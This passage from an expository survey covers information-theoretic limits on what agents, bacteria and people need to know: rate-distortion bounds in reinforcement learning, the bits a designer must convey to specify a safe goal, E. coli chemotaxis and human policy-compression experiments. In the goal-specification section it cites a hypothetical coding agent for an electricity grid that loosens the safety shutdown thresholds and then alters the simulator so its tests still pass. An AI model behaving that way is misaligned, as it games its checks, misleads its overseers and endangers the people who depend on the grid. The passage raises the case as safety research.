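The bit-equivalent is a rate-distortion function with the environment as its source. Russo and Van Roy (2018) had already defined such a function for decisions under uncertainty in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*. In their illustration, an outpost sends messages about the environment, and the function gives the average amount of information the outpost must send. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021) use the function in *Deciding What to Learn* to choose what an agent should try to learn. An agent with little time can aim for an action that is good enough, which takes fewer bits to identify than the best one. *On Rate-Distortion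 Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that even with no loss allowed, the number of bits can't exceed the entropy of the best action.

The 20 bits for a random world are at one end of such a curve. If we treat each of the 1,048,576 policies as a separate slot machine, the highest possible reward has a bit-equivalent of 20 bits, and lower rewards correspond to fewer bits. For example, if reward were the share of states in which the agent takes the right action, being right in 90% of states would require 13.7 bits.

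Zhu and Van Roy introduced the bit-equivalent to define open-ended environments, in which an agent can keep finding useful information at a steady rate. An endless supply of slot machines is not open-ended if their average payouts are independent draws from one distribution, because naming the best machine so far takes at most 10 bits after 1,000 tries and at most 20 after a million.

One open-ended example has infinitely many switches. Turning a switch on changes the reward by a fixed, unknown amount. Across switches, these amounts average −1 with a standard deviation of 1, so about one switch in six is worth turning on. Each unit of expected reward requires at least 2.9 bits. About 7.6 bits are enough, because an agent with that much information can learn which switches in a group of 12 are worth turning on, which earns about one unit on average. The reward can therefore grow without limit,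 but only if the agent keeps learning. The definition does not yet cover environments in which actions change the state.

### How many bits it takes to specify a goal

An agent's policy also depends on information about its goal. For an artificial agent, much of this information comes from a designer, who may be unable to describe everything that matters. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how many bits the designer must convey before it is safe for a highly capable agent to pursue the resulting goal.

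Let r be the true reward, which measures how much the designer values each outcome, and let r̂ be the proxy that the agent maximizes. If the agent's only information about r comes from a message of k bits, then k is at least the mutual information I(r;r̂). In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, each choice between two responses conveys at most 1 bit.

Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and does little harm. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random objective might rearrange the world to suit it. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold v, which lies between the results of these two approaches. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must satisfy

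I(r;r̂) ≥ (1/p) D(v ‖ u)

Here u is the average true reward from maximizing the best uninformed objective, plus half its standard deviation. D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities v and u. Each outcome has an average chance, across environments, that an agent trying to bring it about would succeed, and p is the highest of these averages.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows its environment and perfectly maximizes a proxy that the designer fixed in advance. The proxy depends only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them. The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, and that which outcomes the agent can reach does not depend on those rewards.

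In the simplest version, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Suppose one in 1,000 is safe, and the agent must reach a safe outcome 90% of the time. For a known set of reachable outcomes, this takes at least

0.9 log₂(0.9/0.001) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.999) ≈ 8.5 bits

Suppose only one outcome in a million is reachable, and the designer doesn't know which ones. We can imagine a million separate menus of outcomes, and the agent will face one of them. The proxy has to rank a safe outcome first on about 90% of the menus, and information about one menu doesn't help with the others. The proxy therefore needs at least 8.5 million bits of information, or about a megabyte.

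Marklund and colleagues expect the real number to be far larger. Their example is a coding agent that manages software for an electricity grid and earns reward for preventing outages and passing simulation tests. It might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. They suggest that describing one outcome could take terabytes, and that the designer might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the theorem depends on how many bits it takes to pick out a safe outcome, not on how many it takes to describe that outcome in full. If one outcome in a billion is safe, picking out a safe one takes about 30 bits. It would take terabytes only if trillions of details all had to be right.

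### Replies to the argument

The assumption of independent rewards is the easiest to dispute. A designer who says "never loosen the safety thresholds" rules out a huge number of outcomes at once. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same reward, where p is the chance of reaching a group. They argue that this may not help, because similar outcomes may all be out of reach together. But a broad group such as "the grid keeps running as it does now" might be within reach in almost every environment. Then p would be close to 1, and the bound in the example would fall from 8.5 million bits to about 8.5.

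Another reply is that the designer doesn't have to convey everything in advance. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), illustrate this with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. The genie could have asked whether he meant food as well. In the example with a million menus, an agent that first learns which menu it faces and then asks about it needs information only about that menu, so the minimum is again 8.5 bits. This works only if the agent asks before it does serious harm and people can judge the outcomes it describes. Van Roy warns that comparing long sequences of events may take too much human effort, and suggests that AI systems could help by debating which sequence is better.

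A designer can also limit how hard the agent optimizes, for example with the KL penalty that developers use for language models. Marklund and colleagues prove that a proxy containing any positive number of bits can then improve on the best uninformed policy, provided that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. The proof doesn't establish how large the improvement is. A stronger limit also reduces what a capable agent could achieve with a good proxy.

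### Three budgets

An agent can use few bits of one kind of information and many of another. Sensed information is measured in bits per step, while the stored amounts are totals.

| Budget | Measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensed while acting | I(S;A) | At most 2 bits per step with 4 actions |
| Stored about the world | I(X;Π) | 20 bits in a random world with 10 states and 4 actions |
| Stored about the goal | I(r;r̂) | At least 8.5 million bits for a million possible menus |

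## How much information bacteria and simulated foragers need

Measurements of flies' photoreceptors showed how much information the cells carry, but not how much of it a fly's behavior requires. Experiments on the bacterium *Escherichia coli* come closer to showing this, because researchers have measured both how much information a cell receives per second and how well it performs with that information.

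### Climbing a chemical gradient

*E. coli* swims in straight runs that last about a second, and between runs it tumbles, which points it in a new random direction. It can't steer. But it tumbles less often when the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, so over many runs it drifts toward the source. The signal it needs is the rate at which the logarithm of the concentration changes:

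s = g × v

Here g is the steepness of the gradient and v is the cell's speed up it.

Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, calculated how fast a cell could climb if it received only a certain amount of information per second. Because a cell's own movement produces the signal, Mattingly and colleagues counted directed information, which covers only the flow from signal to behavior. They considered every rule by which past signals could affect tumbling, and found the highest drift speed for each information rate I, in bits per second:

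drift speed / swimming speed ≤ F √(I ln 2 / 12D)

D measures how quickly random jostling turns a swimming cell off course. F is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how the cell tumbles, and it is 0.53 for a typical cell.

Because the advantage over guessing grows with the square root of the information, even a tiny amount of information helps considerably. The bird with two feeders needs 0.0026 bits to choose the full feeder 53% of the time and 0.010 bits to choose it 56% of the time, so four times the information doubles its advantage. *E. coli* can climb a concentration gradient at about 6% of its swimming speed with a hundredth of a bit per second. It would need about 1 bit per second to know before every tumble whether the concentration was rising or falling.

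Mattingly and colleagues estimated the actual information rate from three measurements. They first tracked cells swimming in a uniform concentration. Cells move in almost the same way in a shallow gradient, so the tracks show what signals they would meet there. The researchers then held other cells in place, changed the concentration by 10% at a time, and used fluorescent proteins to measure the response of the kinases, enzymes that pass on the signal from the cell's receptors. Finally, they measured how much kinase activity fluctuates when the concentration is constant. From the signal, the response and this noise, they calculated an information rate of 0.22 g² bits per second, with g measured per millimeter.

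They also tracked cells in real gradients to see how fast they climbed. The table follows the curves they fitted to the data.

| Steepness (per mm) | Information (bits per second) | Drift speed (μm per second) | Highest possible speed (μm per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.009 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.035 | 1.7 | 2.6 |

In the middle row, the kinases receive one bit about every two minutes.

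The cells climbed at 66% of the highest speed their information allows, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. By the square-root law, an ideal cell would need only 44% of the information the kinases carry to climb as fast. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because the bound assumes that a cell responds instantly to the current signal, whereas a real cell has to compare concentrations over time. Some information may also be lost between the kinases and the motors that turn the flagella. *Quantification of Information Flow by Dual Reporter System* (2025) describes a way to estimate how much reaches the motors, using two of them as separate readouts of the same internal signal.

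The bound also takes the cell's tumbling behavior as given. A typical cell tumbles more often than is best in open liquid, so a cell that behaved differently could climb faster with the same information. Frequent tumbling may be an advantage in a gel, where cells have to back out of dead ends.

### What limits the cell's sensing

In 1977, the physicists Howard Berg and Edward Purcell pointed out that molecules reach a cell's surface at random, so even a count of every arriving molecule would give only an estimate of the concentration. They argued that bacteria sense concentration nearly as accurately as this randomness allows.

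Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, calculated the limit in bits and found that the cells are far from it. In very shallow gradients, the kinases carry at most about 1.4% of the information in the arriving molecules. The share rises to about 10% in the steepest gradient they considered, but mainly because a perfect counter gains less and less as the signal gets stronger. Most of the noise comes from the cell's own signaling. Mattingly and colleagues suggest possible reasons why the cells fall so far short of the limit, including the need to work across a wide range of concentrations, competing tasks such as staying near a peak, and the energy that better sensing would take.

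*E. coli* therefore uses its information well but acquires little of what is available. Ten times as much information would raise its top speed by a factor of only about 3.2. This fits the simulations in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (Endres, 2026), in which an ideal cell that used all the information in arriving molecules drifted a few times faster than a realistic one.

In a later paper, *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026), Endres argues that a bacterium can lose information and still climb a chemical gradient well. Noise makes some runs too long and others too short, but in a shallow gradient these errors cancel out on average, so the drift speed doesn't change. Larger cells, such as the slime mold *Dictyostelium*, compare concentrations across their bodies and choose a direction, so noise sends them the wrong way. In the data Endres presents, the slime mold's performance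 follows the signal-to-noise ratio, but *E. coli*'s does not.

This argument is compatible with the information bound. Endres adds noise without changing how strongly the cell responds, whereas the bound gives the speed a cell would reach with the best response at each information rate. A cell with less noise could respond more strongly to small changes and climb faster.

Responding more strongly is not always better, however. Das and ten Wolde (2026), in *Navigation driven by bidirectional information transmission between sensing and actuation*, follow information in both directions around the loop. Feedforward information flows from the surroundings to the cell's internal signal. Feedback information flows from the internal signal, through the cell's movement, to what it will sense next. For a cell that senses direction and tries to stay near a peak in a shallow gradient, they prove that

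performance = feedforward × 2/(x + 1/x), where x = √((2 × feedback + 1)² − 1)

Feedforward and feedback information are both measured in nats, each over the time its source signal persists. Performance is the inverse of the variance in the cell's position, in suitable units. More feedforward information always improves performance, but the best amount of feedback information is 0.21 nats (0.30 bits). At 1.44 bits of feedback, performance falls to 63% of its best value because the cell reacts too strongly to noise in its own sensor.

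A similar formula with no fitted parameters, for cells that compare concentrations over time, matched simulations of *E. coli* in shallow gradients. In these simulations too, cells climbed fastest at an intermediate level of feedback.

### Information that keeps a system in existence

The *E. coli* experiments measure success by climbing speed. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) use continued existence instead, because they want a measure that doesn't depend on assigning a goal to the system. They define semantic information as the information a system has about its surroundings that it needs to keep existing.

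To find it, they imagine scrambling the correlations between a system and its environment. Some birds hide food in a forest and remember where. If we moved each bird to a random forest, its memories would be just as detailed but would no longer match its surroundings, and more birds would starve. Moving rocks between fields would barely change how many crumble within a year. Hurricanes moved to other stretches of warm ocean would also last about as long, although they, unlike rocks, need a constant supply of energy.

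Let V be the viability of the system, a number for how well it continues to exist after a chosen time. The viability value of its information is

V(actual) − V(fully scrambled)

The value is negative if information does harm, as it would for a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it.

Full scrambling shows only whether information matters. To measure how much of it matters, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble only part of it. They sort the environment's states into groups, then preserve the system's information about which group the environment is in and scramble its information about which state within that group. The amount of semantic information is the smallest number of bits that such a scrambling can preserve while leaving viability unchanged.

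In one example, food is in one of five places in a row, and an agent in the middle place knows which. This knowledge amounts to 2.32 bits of information. The agent eats as soon as it is within one place of the food, so it can already reach food in any of the three central places and doesn't need to tell them apart. Treating those three places as one leaves 1.37 bits of semantic information.

The same method applies to information that a system acquires as it acts, called observed semantic information. A bacterium's ongoing measurements are of this kind, whereas the birds' memories are stored semantic information.

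Semantic information and relevant information both leave out bits that make no difference, but semantic information is based on survival and relevant information on a given reward. Relevant information is also a minimum over all possible policies, whereas scrambling degrades a system's information without changing how the system responds to it. If the agent in the row only had to choose between walking left and walking right, its relevant information would be 0.4 bits. It must go the correct way when the food is at either end, which happens two times in five, and can toss a coin otherwise.

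Kolchinsky and Wolpert object that a measure based on reward reflects what matters to the scientist who chose the reward. They acknowledge that a scientist also has to choose the viability function, the time span and the boundary between system and environment. But they argue that viability is defined for any physical system, and that an agent has to go on existing to pursue almost any goal. A salmon that swims upriver, spawns and dies is hard to fit into this account, because knowing the route helps it reproduce but not survive.

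One measure of viability is negative entropy, because only a small fraction of the ways to arrange an organism's atoms would make a living thing. This measure lets researchers compare the value of information with the energy needed to acquire it. But a system can have low entropy without being alive, and its entropy can stay low while it changes into a different kind of thing.

### A forager with a noisy sensor

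In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) use expected lifetime instead. Their simulated forager burns fuel as it moves across a plane at a constant speed, and dies when the fuel runs out. It detects food within a distance R, turns toward it, and collects it once within a smaller distance r.

Sowinski and colleagues scrambled the forager's information by adding an error to the direction it took. The error was uniformly distributed up to a fraction η of a half-turn either way, so each detection provided log₂(1/η) bits. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels.

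Lifetime stays nearly constant as the noise increases, up to the point where the forager starts to miss food at the edge of its range. That happens when the largest error has a sine of r/R, so the threshold is

log₂[π / arcsin(r/R)] bits

In the main simulations, R was four times r, so the largest harmless error was 14.5 degrees and the threshold was 3.6 bits per detection. A perfect sensor would provide infinitely many bits. A sensor accurate to within 1 degree provides 7.5 bits and could lose 3.9 of them with little effect on survival.

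Below the threshold, each bit lost halves the forager's chance of reaching food at the edge of its range. The chance is 50% at 2.6 bits and 8% at zero. An extra bit therefore helps most near the threshold, where Sowinski and colleagues find that lifetime rises fastest. One more bit hardly extends the life of a forager that starts with almost no information.

Above the threshold, a better sensor still raises viability slightly, because a forager that sets off at a slight angle has to travel farther. The strict definition allows no loss of viability, so it would require a perfect sensor. Sowinski and colleagues' threshold allows a small loss, as the corrected definition of relevant information does for near-ties. By their formula, a forager at the threshold still lives at least 96% as long as one with a perfect sensor.

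The threshold was the same at six speeds and for four ways of searching, including random walks. But how useful the information is depends on the surroundings. A blind forager still runs into some food, and if it moves fast enough through a rich environment, that food keeps it alive indefinitely.

### When more information brings in less food

*Information Maximization Fails to Maximize Expected Utility in a Simple Foraging Model* (Agarwala, Chiel and Thomas, 2018) studies a creature that, unlike the forager above, has to choose between eating and finding out where food is. It lives on a ring of cells with a moving source of food. At each step, the source moves one cell left or right with probability x each way, and otherwise stays put. The creature can jump to any cell, where it collects food and learns its distance from the source but not the direction. Cells nearer the source have more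 food.

Suppose the creature knows where the source is now, and x is 0.3. If it jumps to that cell, it will probably get the most food on this step, but if the source moves, the creature won't know which way. If it jumps to the next cell along, the source will be zero, one or two cells away. Each distance corresponds to a different move, so the creature will know exactly where the source is. The first jump provides 0.97 bits about the source's move and the second provides 1.57. But if food averages 10 units at the source, 6 one cell away and 4 two cells away, the first jump brings in 7.6 units on average and the second 6.6.

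Agarwala and colleagues compared the long-run performance of three strategies for x between ¼ and ⅓. One always seeks the most information, and another always jumps to the source's most likely position. A hybrid seeks information until it has located the source, then jumps to the most likely position. Always seeking information yielded the most information about the source, but it yielded the most food only when the source's movement was least predictable. The hybrid did best when the movement was most predictable, and always jumping to the most likely position did best in between.

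They present this as a counterexample to the idea that the best behavior for survival must also be best at handling information, and they quote an argument for parsimony as similar in spirit. But a creature that gathers extra information and eats less doesn't contradict the parsimony hypothesis, which is that organisms should use no more bits than their success requires. The result does rule out using the amount of information gathered as a stand-in for success.

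### Replicators in changing light

In one setting, information does have a fixed exchange rate with success. Piñero, Sowinski and colleagues (2025), in *Information bounds production in replicator systems*, study molecules that copy themselves in a tank with fresh material flowing in and the mixture flowing out. Conditions change from one active phase to the next, and each condition favors the type of molecule that copies itself fastest in it. Productivity is the average rate at which replicators flow out. If each phase lasts long enough for the favored type to take over, then

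productivity = best case − Ω [H(R) − I(R;Y) + D]

In the best case, the tank starts every phase with only the favored type. R is the type that will be favored, and Y is anything that affects the starting mix, such as traces of the previous phase. D is the KL divergence of the best mix for each Y from the actual mix. The constant Ω converts nats into output and is larger when material flows quickly and the favored type copies itself slowly.

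With the best starting mix, D is zero, so information about the coming conditions adds exactly Ω × I(R;Y) to productivity. Piñero and colleagues compare this to Kelly's gambler, with the starting mix as the bet. The best mix differs from the gambler's bets, which follow the odds alone, because slow replicators need a larger share at the start.

One application of the theory is a simulation of two real molecules that copy themselves under light. One wins in weak light with a rate constant of 2.88, and the other wins in strong light with a rate constant of 11.2. If weak and strong light are equally common and nothing predicts which comes next, the formula gives a best starting mix of about 80% of the weak-light winner and 20% of the strong-light winner.

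Such a system can use information without a sensor or brain. Between active phases, the tank is closed and dark, and slow reactions convert one type into the other. If the dark phase is short, the mix still reflects the previous light, which serves as a memory. But these reactions can't always produce the best mix, and a memory can do harm if it shifts the mix the wrong way. Suppose two equally fast types are favored equally often, and nine times in ten the next phase favors the same type as the last. The previous phase then provides 0.53 bits of information about which type the next one will favor. A tank that started each phase with 90% of its mix in the less likely type would do worse than one that always started with equal amounts, and the loss would be about as large as the gain from 2 bits of information.

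## How much information people use when they choose

Psychologists can estimate from choices alone how much information people use, whereas the *E. coli* experiments measured information inside the cell. In *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, Lai and Gershman (2024) did this with 200 people who learned by trial and error which of three keys to press for each of three pictures. The picture is the state S, the key is the action A, and I(S;A) is the information a person uses. According to the theory of policy compression, this amount is limited, and people follow the policy that earns the most reward within the limit.

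The best policy has the same form as the colony's. It starts from how often the person presses each key overall and shifts toward keys that suit the current picture. People who use little information should therefore favor the keys they press most often, even for pictures that call for different keys.

### Placing a person against the trade-off curve

Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025), in *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making*, used a typical version of the task. A person sees one of four pictures, each equally often, and presses one of four keys. Each picture has its own right key, which earns a reward of 1 three times in four. Any other key earns it one time in four. The best possible policies give these points on the trade-off curve:

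| Right key pressed | Average reward | Information used |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.375 | 0 bits |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.21 bits |
| 70% | 0.60 | 0.64 bits |
| 90% | 0.70 | 1.37 bits |
| 100% | 0.75 | 2 bits |

To place a person on the graph, researchers count how often the person pressed each key for each picture, estimate I(S;A) from the counts, and compare the person's average reward with the curve. People can fall below the curve. For example, someone who presses the right keys for two pictures but swaps the keys for the other two uses 2 bits and earns an average reward of 0.50. The best policy needs only 0.21 bits to earn that much.

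Liu and colleagues ran four experiments, with 97, 99, 153 and 119 people, and report that people were close to the curve in all of them. This is weak evidence for policy compression, because when every picture has its own key, anyone whose mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong keys is exactly on the curve, whatever caused the mistakes. In Lai and Gershman's tasks, some of which had keys that suited several pictures, most people deviated from the curve.

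### The pull of common actions

Tasks in which some pictures appear more often than others provide a better test. In one of Lai and Gershman's tasks, one picture appeared in 60% of trials and the other two in 20% each. Someone who ignored the pictures and always pressed the common picture's key would be right 60% of the time. People used about as much information as when the pictures were equally common, but earned more. When they made mistakes on the rarer pictures, they pressed the common picture's key more often than the other wrong key, although both paid the same. The effect was small, at 0.25 standard deviations for one rarer picture and 0.15 for the other.

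In another task, one key always earned a reward, whatever the picture. For two of the pictures, a second key was just as good. For these pictures, people preferred the key that worked for every picture, by 0.31 and 0.34 standard deviations. Under a standard learning model, they would press the two keys equally often.

This task also shows that people can use far more information than they need. Pressing the shared key every time earns the highest possible reward with zero bits, and Lai and Gershman had told people that pictures could share a best key. Yet people used only slightly less information (0.20 standard deviations) than in a comparison task where each picture had its own best key.

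### Time, number of pictures and size of reward

Lai and Gershman compare choosing a key to reading a code word bit by bit, so using more information should take longer. A single press uses log₂[π(a|s)/p(a)] bits. Suppose a person presses a key 90% of the time for a certain picture (π(a|s) = 0.9). That press uses 1.85 bits if the key makes up a quarter of all presses (p(a) = 0.25), but only 0.58 bits if it makes up 60%, so it should be slower in the first case. In all of their tasks, people who used more information tended to take longer to respond, with correlations from 0.51 to 0.67.

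Shortening the time allowed from 2 seconds to 1 lowered the information people used by 0.50 standard deviations. People also pressed the most common key by mistake more often, but other mistakes did not increase.

Liu and Gershman (2025), in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, tested 75 people with six pictures, seven keys and time limits of 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds. One key was safe and always earned 0.2. Each of the other six earned 1 when its own picture was shown and lost 0.18 when any other picture was shown. Responses were about 0.27 seconds slower for each additional bit of information people used. With less time, people used less information and pressed the safe key more often. Always pressing that key is the best policy for someone who ignores the pictures.

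If using information takes time, the best amount to use depends on the pause between trials. Suppose a trial in the four-picture task takes 0.6 seconds, plus 0.27 seconds per bit, plus a pause. With no pause, a person earns the most per second by using about 0.5 bits. With a two-second pause, the best amount is about 1.9 bits, because using less saves only a small part of each trial. In Liu and colleagues' first experiment, people did use more information when the pauses were longer.

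They also used more information when there were more pictures. The second experiment had two, four or six pictures, and the third had two, six or seven. However, Gershman and Lai (2021) had earlier applied the same analysis to data from schizophrenia patients and found that the information used did not rise steadily with the number of pictures. They took this as a sign that people were spreading a roughly fixed resource over more pictures.

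The fourth experiment varied the reward. A right answer usually earned 2.5 cents in one block and 0.025 cents in the other, and every trial lasted 1.5 seconds, so answering quickly saved no time. People used more information when the reward was larger.

### A fixed limit or a price per bit

A fixed limit on information doesn't explain the effect of reward size, because multiplying all rewards by 100 doesn't change which policy is best for a given number of bits. If each bit instead takes mental effort to use, a larger reward makes more bits worth using.

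Economists call this trade-off rational inattention. Christopher Sims argued in 2003 that people respond slowly and imprecisely to economic news because they can process only a limited amount of information. Many later models replace the limit with a fixed penalty for each bit processed.

Liu and colleagues compared three models of how people use information: one with no penalty, one with a constant penalty per bit, and one with a penalty per bit that rises as people use more bits. In all four experiments, people used less information than would have earned them the most, even after accounting for time. The rising penalty predicted their behavior best, so people may stop using more information because the penalty becomes too large rather than because they reach a sharp limit.

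The evidence for how effort depends on the number of bits people use is weaker than the evidence that reward matters. Liu and colleagues fitted this relationship after seeing the data, and assumed that everyone follows the best policy for the number of bits they use. People who had forgotten some of the keys would also appear to be saving effort. In the low-reward block, a right answer earned at most 0.001 cents more than a wrong one, so the model predicted that people would ignore the pictures. They didn't, so Liu and colleagues had to assume that people valued being right 75% as much as in the high-reward block.

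### Reaching toward familiar targets

People who repeatedly reach in one direction later veer toward it when they aim elsewhere. Deng and Haith (2024), in *Use-dependent Biases as Optimal Action under Information Bottleneck*, explain this with the same theory. Suppose the cost of a reach is half the square of its error, and the person's reaches overall follow a bell curve around a usual direction s₀. For a target in direction s, the best policy aims on average at

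(βs + εs₀) / (β + ε)

where ε is the inverse of the bell curve's variance. If β is nine times ε, a person aiming at a target 30 degrees from the usual direction will reach 27 degrees.

Deng and Haith had 28 people reach for targets with each hand. When 70% of the reaches were to the middle of seven targets, reaches to the other targets shifted toward the middle one by 7.2% of the distance to it with the non-dominant hand and 3.9% with the dominant hand. They had predicted this difference because they assumed that the brain uses less information to control the non-dominant hand, whose movements vary more. But they did not measure this information, and movements can also vary for other reasons.

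They also reanalyzed data from 16 people who reached either slowly or fast. Slow reaches veered toward the middle of the range of targets, but fast ones did not. A fast reach leaves little time to correct a bad start, and a model of arm control suggested that this makes the penalty for errors in the starting direction 6.7 times as large. In the formula, the larger penalty reduces a 3-degree shift to about half a degree.

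The prediction works only if β stays constant while errors become more serious, which means that people use more information. If the number of bits were fixed, β would fall by the same factor and the shift would stay at 3 degrees. Although Deng and Haith present their theory as a fixed limit, this result fits better with the idea that people use another bit only when it improves the outcome by at least a set amount. This account also explains why hurrying has opposite effects in the two kinds of task. A deadline for pressing a key leaves less time to use information, whereas a fast reach makes the same error more serious.

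### Planning charged in bits

These tasks involve single choices. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends policy compression to tasks with many steps by subtracting a weight times I(S;A) from the total reward. But people also think about steps they haven't reached yet, which takes effort before they act.

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2020), in *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing*, include this effort by adding up, over all the places a person might pass through, the KL divergence between the planned action and a random choice:

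planning cost = Σ D(planned action ‖ uniform choice)

A route from corner to corner of a 9-by-9 grid takes at least 16 moves, so planning all of them, at 2 bits per move, would take at least 32 bits. Because a person can plan again later, they can use less information by planning the next few moves carefully and leaving the rest vague. In a simulation with four rooms, the best plans were most detailed for nearby steps and for the doorways on the way to the goal.

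Ho and colleagues then had 50 people solve 50 mazes of this size and timed how long they waited before their first move. The predicted planning cost explained 12% of the variation between mazes in average waiting time, compared with 0.3% for the number of places examined by A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. Like other penalties with a uniform default policy, planning cost includes more than the information used.

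### What few trials do to the estimates

Estimates of mutual information from a small number of choices tend to be too high, because chance differences look like responses to the pictures. Suppose a person sees two pictures twice each and tosses a coin every time to choose between two keys. The person uses no information, but calculating I(S;A) directly from the counts gives 0.28 bits on average. For someone who ignores the pictures over a larger number of trials, N, the average error is roughly

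(pictures − 1) × (keys − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

This is only 0.03 bits in Lai and Gershman's experiment, which had three pictures, three keys and 90 trials, but 0.23 bits in Liu and Gershman's, which had six pictures, seven keys and 96 trials.

Both studies use a Bayesian estimator, which combines the counts with a prior assumption about how people respond. A strong prior makes the responses to different pictures look more alike, which lowers the estimate. Liu and Gershman chose a very weak prior, which adds a hundredth of a press to each count. They chose it because it kept people from appearing above the curve, where nobody can be, so the absence of people there is not a finding. The weak prior also leaves most of the estimate's upward error in place, so some people may look less efficient than they are.

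The error matters most when the conditions of an experiment differ in size. Liu and colleagues' second experiment had six keys and about 60 trials per block. For someone pressing keys at random, direct calculation would add about 0.06 bits with two pictures and 0.30 bits with six, so part of the apparent increase with the number of pictures may be an artifact. The same applies to the increase from six pictures to seven, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence that people had not reached a ceiling. Blocks with long pauses also had fewer trials, so the error raises their estimates more, which is the direction the theory predicts. However, response times, which don't depend on the estimates, also rose with longer pauses and more pictures.

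The experiments on reward size and on time limits are safer, because they compared blocks with the same numbers of pictures, keys and trials.

### Memory and learning as other explanations

People would also do worse with more pictures if their memory held only a few items or faded over time, so a drop in performance alone isn't enough to distinguish these memory limits from policy compression. The conference abstract *A rate-distortion theory analysis of human bounded rational learning* proposes policy compression as an alternative explanation for data that the original researchers attributed to fading memory.

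Lai and Gershman therefore compared their theory with a standard learning model and with one that adds a limited, fading working memory. Neither of these two models predicted the preference for common keys, and both wrongly predicted that people who use more information respond faster. *An information-theoretic perspective on speed-accuracy trade-offs and set-size effects* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2024) tested another kind of model, in which evidence for each key builds up until the evidence for one key reaches a threshold. This model reproduced the rise in the amount of information people used when there were more pictures, but not the rise in their response times.

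These comparisons rule out some models without a limit or penalty on information, but not all of them. None of the rival models included a simple habit of repeating common keys, which could also produce the preference. Lai and Gershman acknowledge that people may repeat actions for other reasons, such as motor habits.

An experiment has to keep what people know constant to separate how they use information from how they learn it. In Lai and Gershman's time-pressure task, people learned the keys under the same time limit they were tested under, so a short limit may also have hurt their learning. Liu and Gershman showed people the correct keys in advance and used the same keys in every block. The time limit still changed how much information people used, which slow learning can't explain.

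Learning still accounts for some of the differences between people. People who were more accurate in Liu and Gershman's training blocks used more information in the test (a correlation of 0.79). Thirteen of the 75 people earned less than 0.15 per trial on average, although always pressing the safe key would have earned 0.2 with zero bits. No limit on information can explain this, because the best policy at every limit earns at least 0.2. Liu and Gershman's simulations suggest that these people misjudged what each key was worth, but the experiment could not separate these errors from a limit on information.

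## Estimating the bits used by agents that see images or read text

When people choose among a few keys in response to a few pictures, researchers can estimate how much information they use by counting how often they press each key after each picture, and more trials reduce the error. Counting doesn't work for a robot with a camera. The number of possible color images of just 64 by 64 pixels has almost 30,000 digits, so the robot will practically never see the same image twice. According to *Beyond Maximum Likelihood* (2014), if two variables have k possible values each, estimating their mutual information by counting takes on the order of k² samples, and even the best method needs on the order of k²/ln k.

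I(S;A) for one decision is easier to estimate when a robot chooses among only four moves. Its network outputs a probability for each move, and averaging these over a few thousand images gives a good estimate. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10⁹⁴ different 20-token messages, far too many to average over in this way.

Finding the least information any agent would need is a separate problem. On a grid, the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm searches for this minimum by adjusting the policy in every state. That is impossible for camera images or conversations because there are too many to list. Training a network produces a policy that works but may not use the fewest bits.

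### Which bound supports which claim

Suppose a task requires 2 bits per step and a trained agent uses 5. One method shows that the agent uses at most 8 bits, and another that it uses at least 4. The task can't require more than 8 bits, because the agent succeeds with no more than that. But the lower bound of 4 bits applies only to the agent, because the agent may use information that doesn't improve its results, like the bird that changes its speed with the color of the lamp.

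| Evidence | What follows for the task |
|---|---|
| Upper bound on the bits one successful agent uses | It requires no more than this |
| Lower bound on the bits one successful agent uses | Nothing |
| Theorem that covers every possible agent | It requires at least this |

### Upper bounds from a default

The KL penalty used in reinforcement learning gives an upper bound on the information an agent uses if the default ignores the observation. A poor default makes the bound too high, as in InfoBot, where the measured bits exceeded what the agent's actions could carry.

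Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, use a bound that builds its default from samples. They draw K states and one sensor reading for each. They then compare how probable each reading is in its own state with how probable it is, on average, in the other K − 1 states:

average of log₂ [p(oᵢ|sᵢ) / mean of p(oᵢ|sⱼ) over the other states]

On average, the formula never gives less than the true mutual information. It also works for actions. For the bird that picks the full feeder nine times in ten, the true value is 0.53 bits, and the formula gives an average of 1.27 bits with K = 2 and 0.54 with K = 101. The formula requires the probabilities p(o|s). A policy network can provide the corresponding probabilities for its own actions, but they aren't available for images from a real camera.

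### Lower bounds and how high they can go

Other methods train a network to tell real pairs of x and y from shuffled ones. The mutual information neural estimator (MINE), introduced in 2018, trains a network F to give each pair a score, and relies on the inequality

I(X;Y) ≥ E[F] over real pairs − ln E[exp(F)] over shuffled pairs

The right-hand side gets closer to the true value as the network gets better at separating the two kinds of pair. Contrastive methods instead train a network to pick the true partner of x from a list of candidates. With 1,024 candidates, their estimate can't exceed 10 bits.

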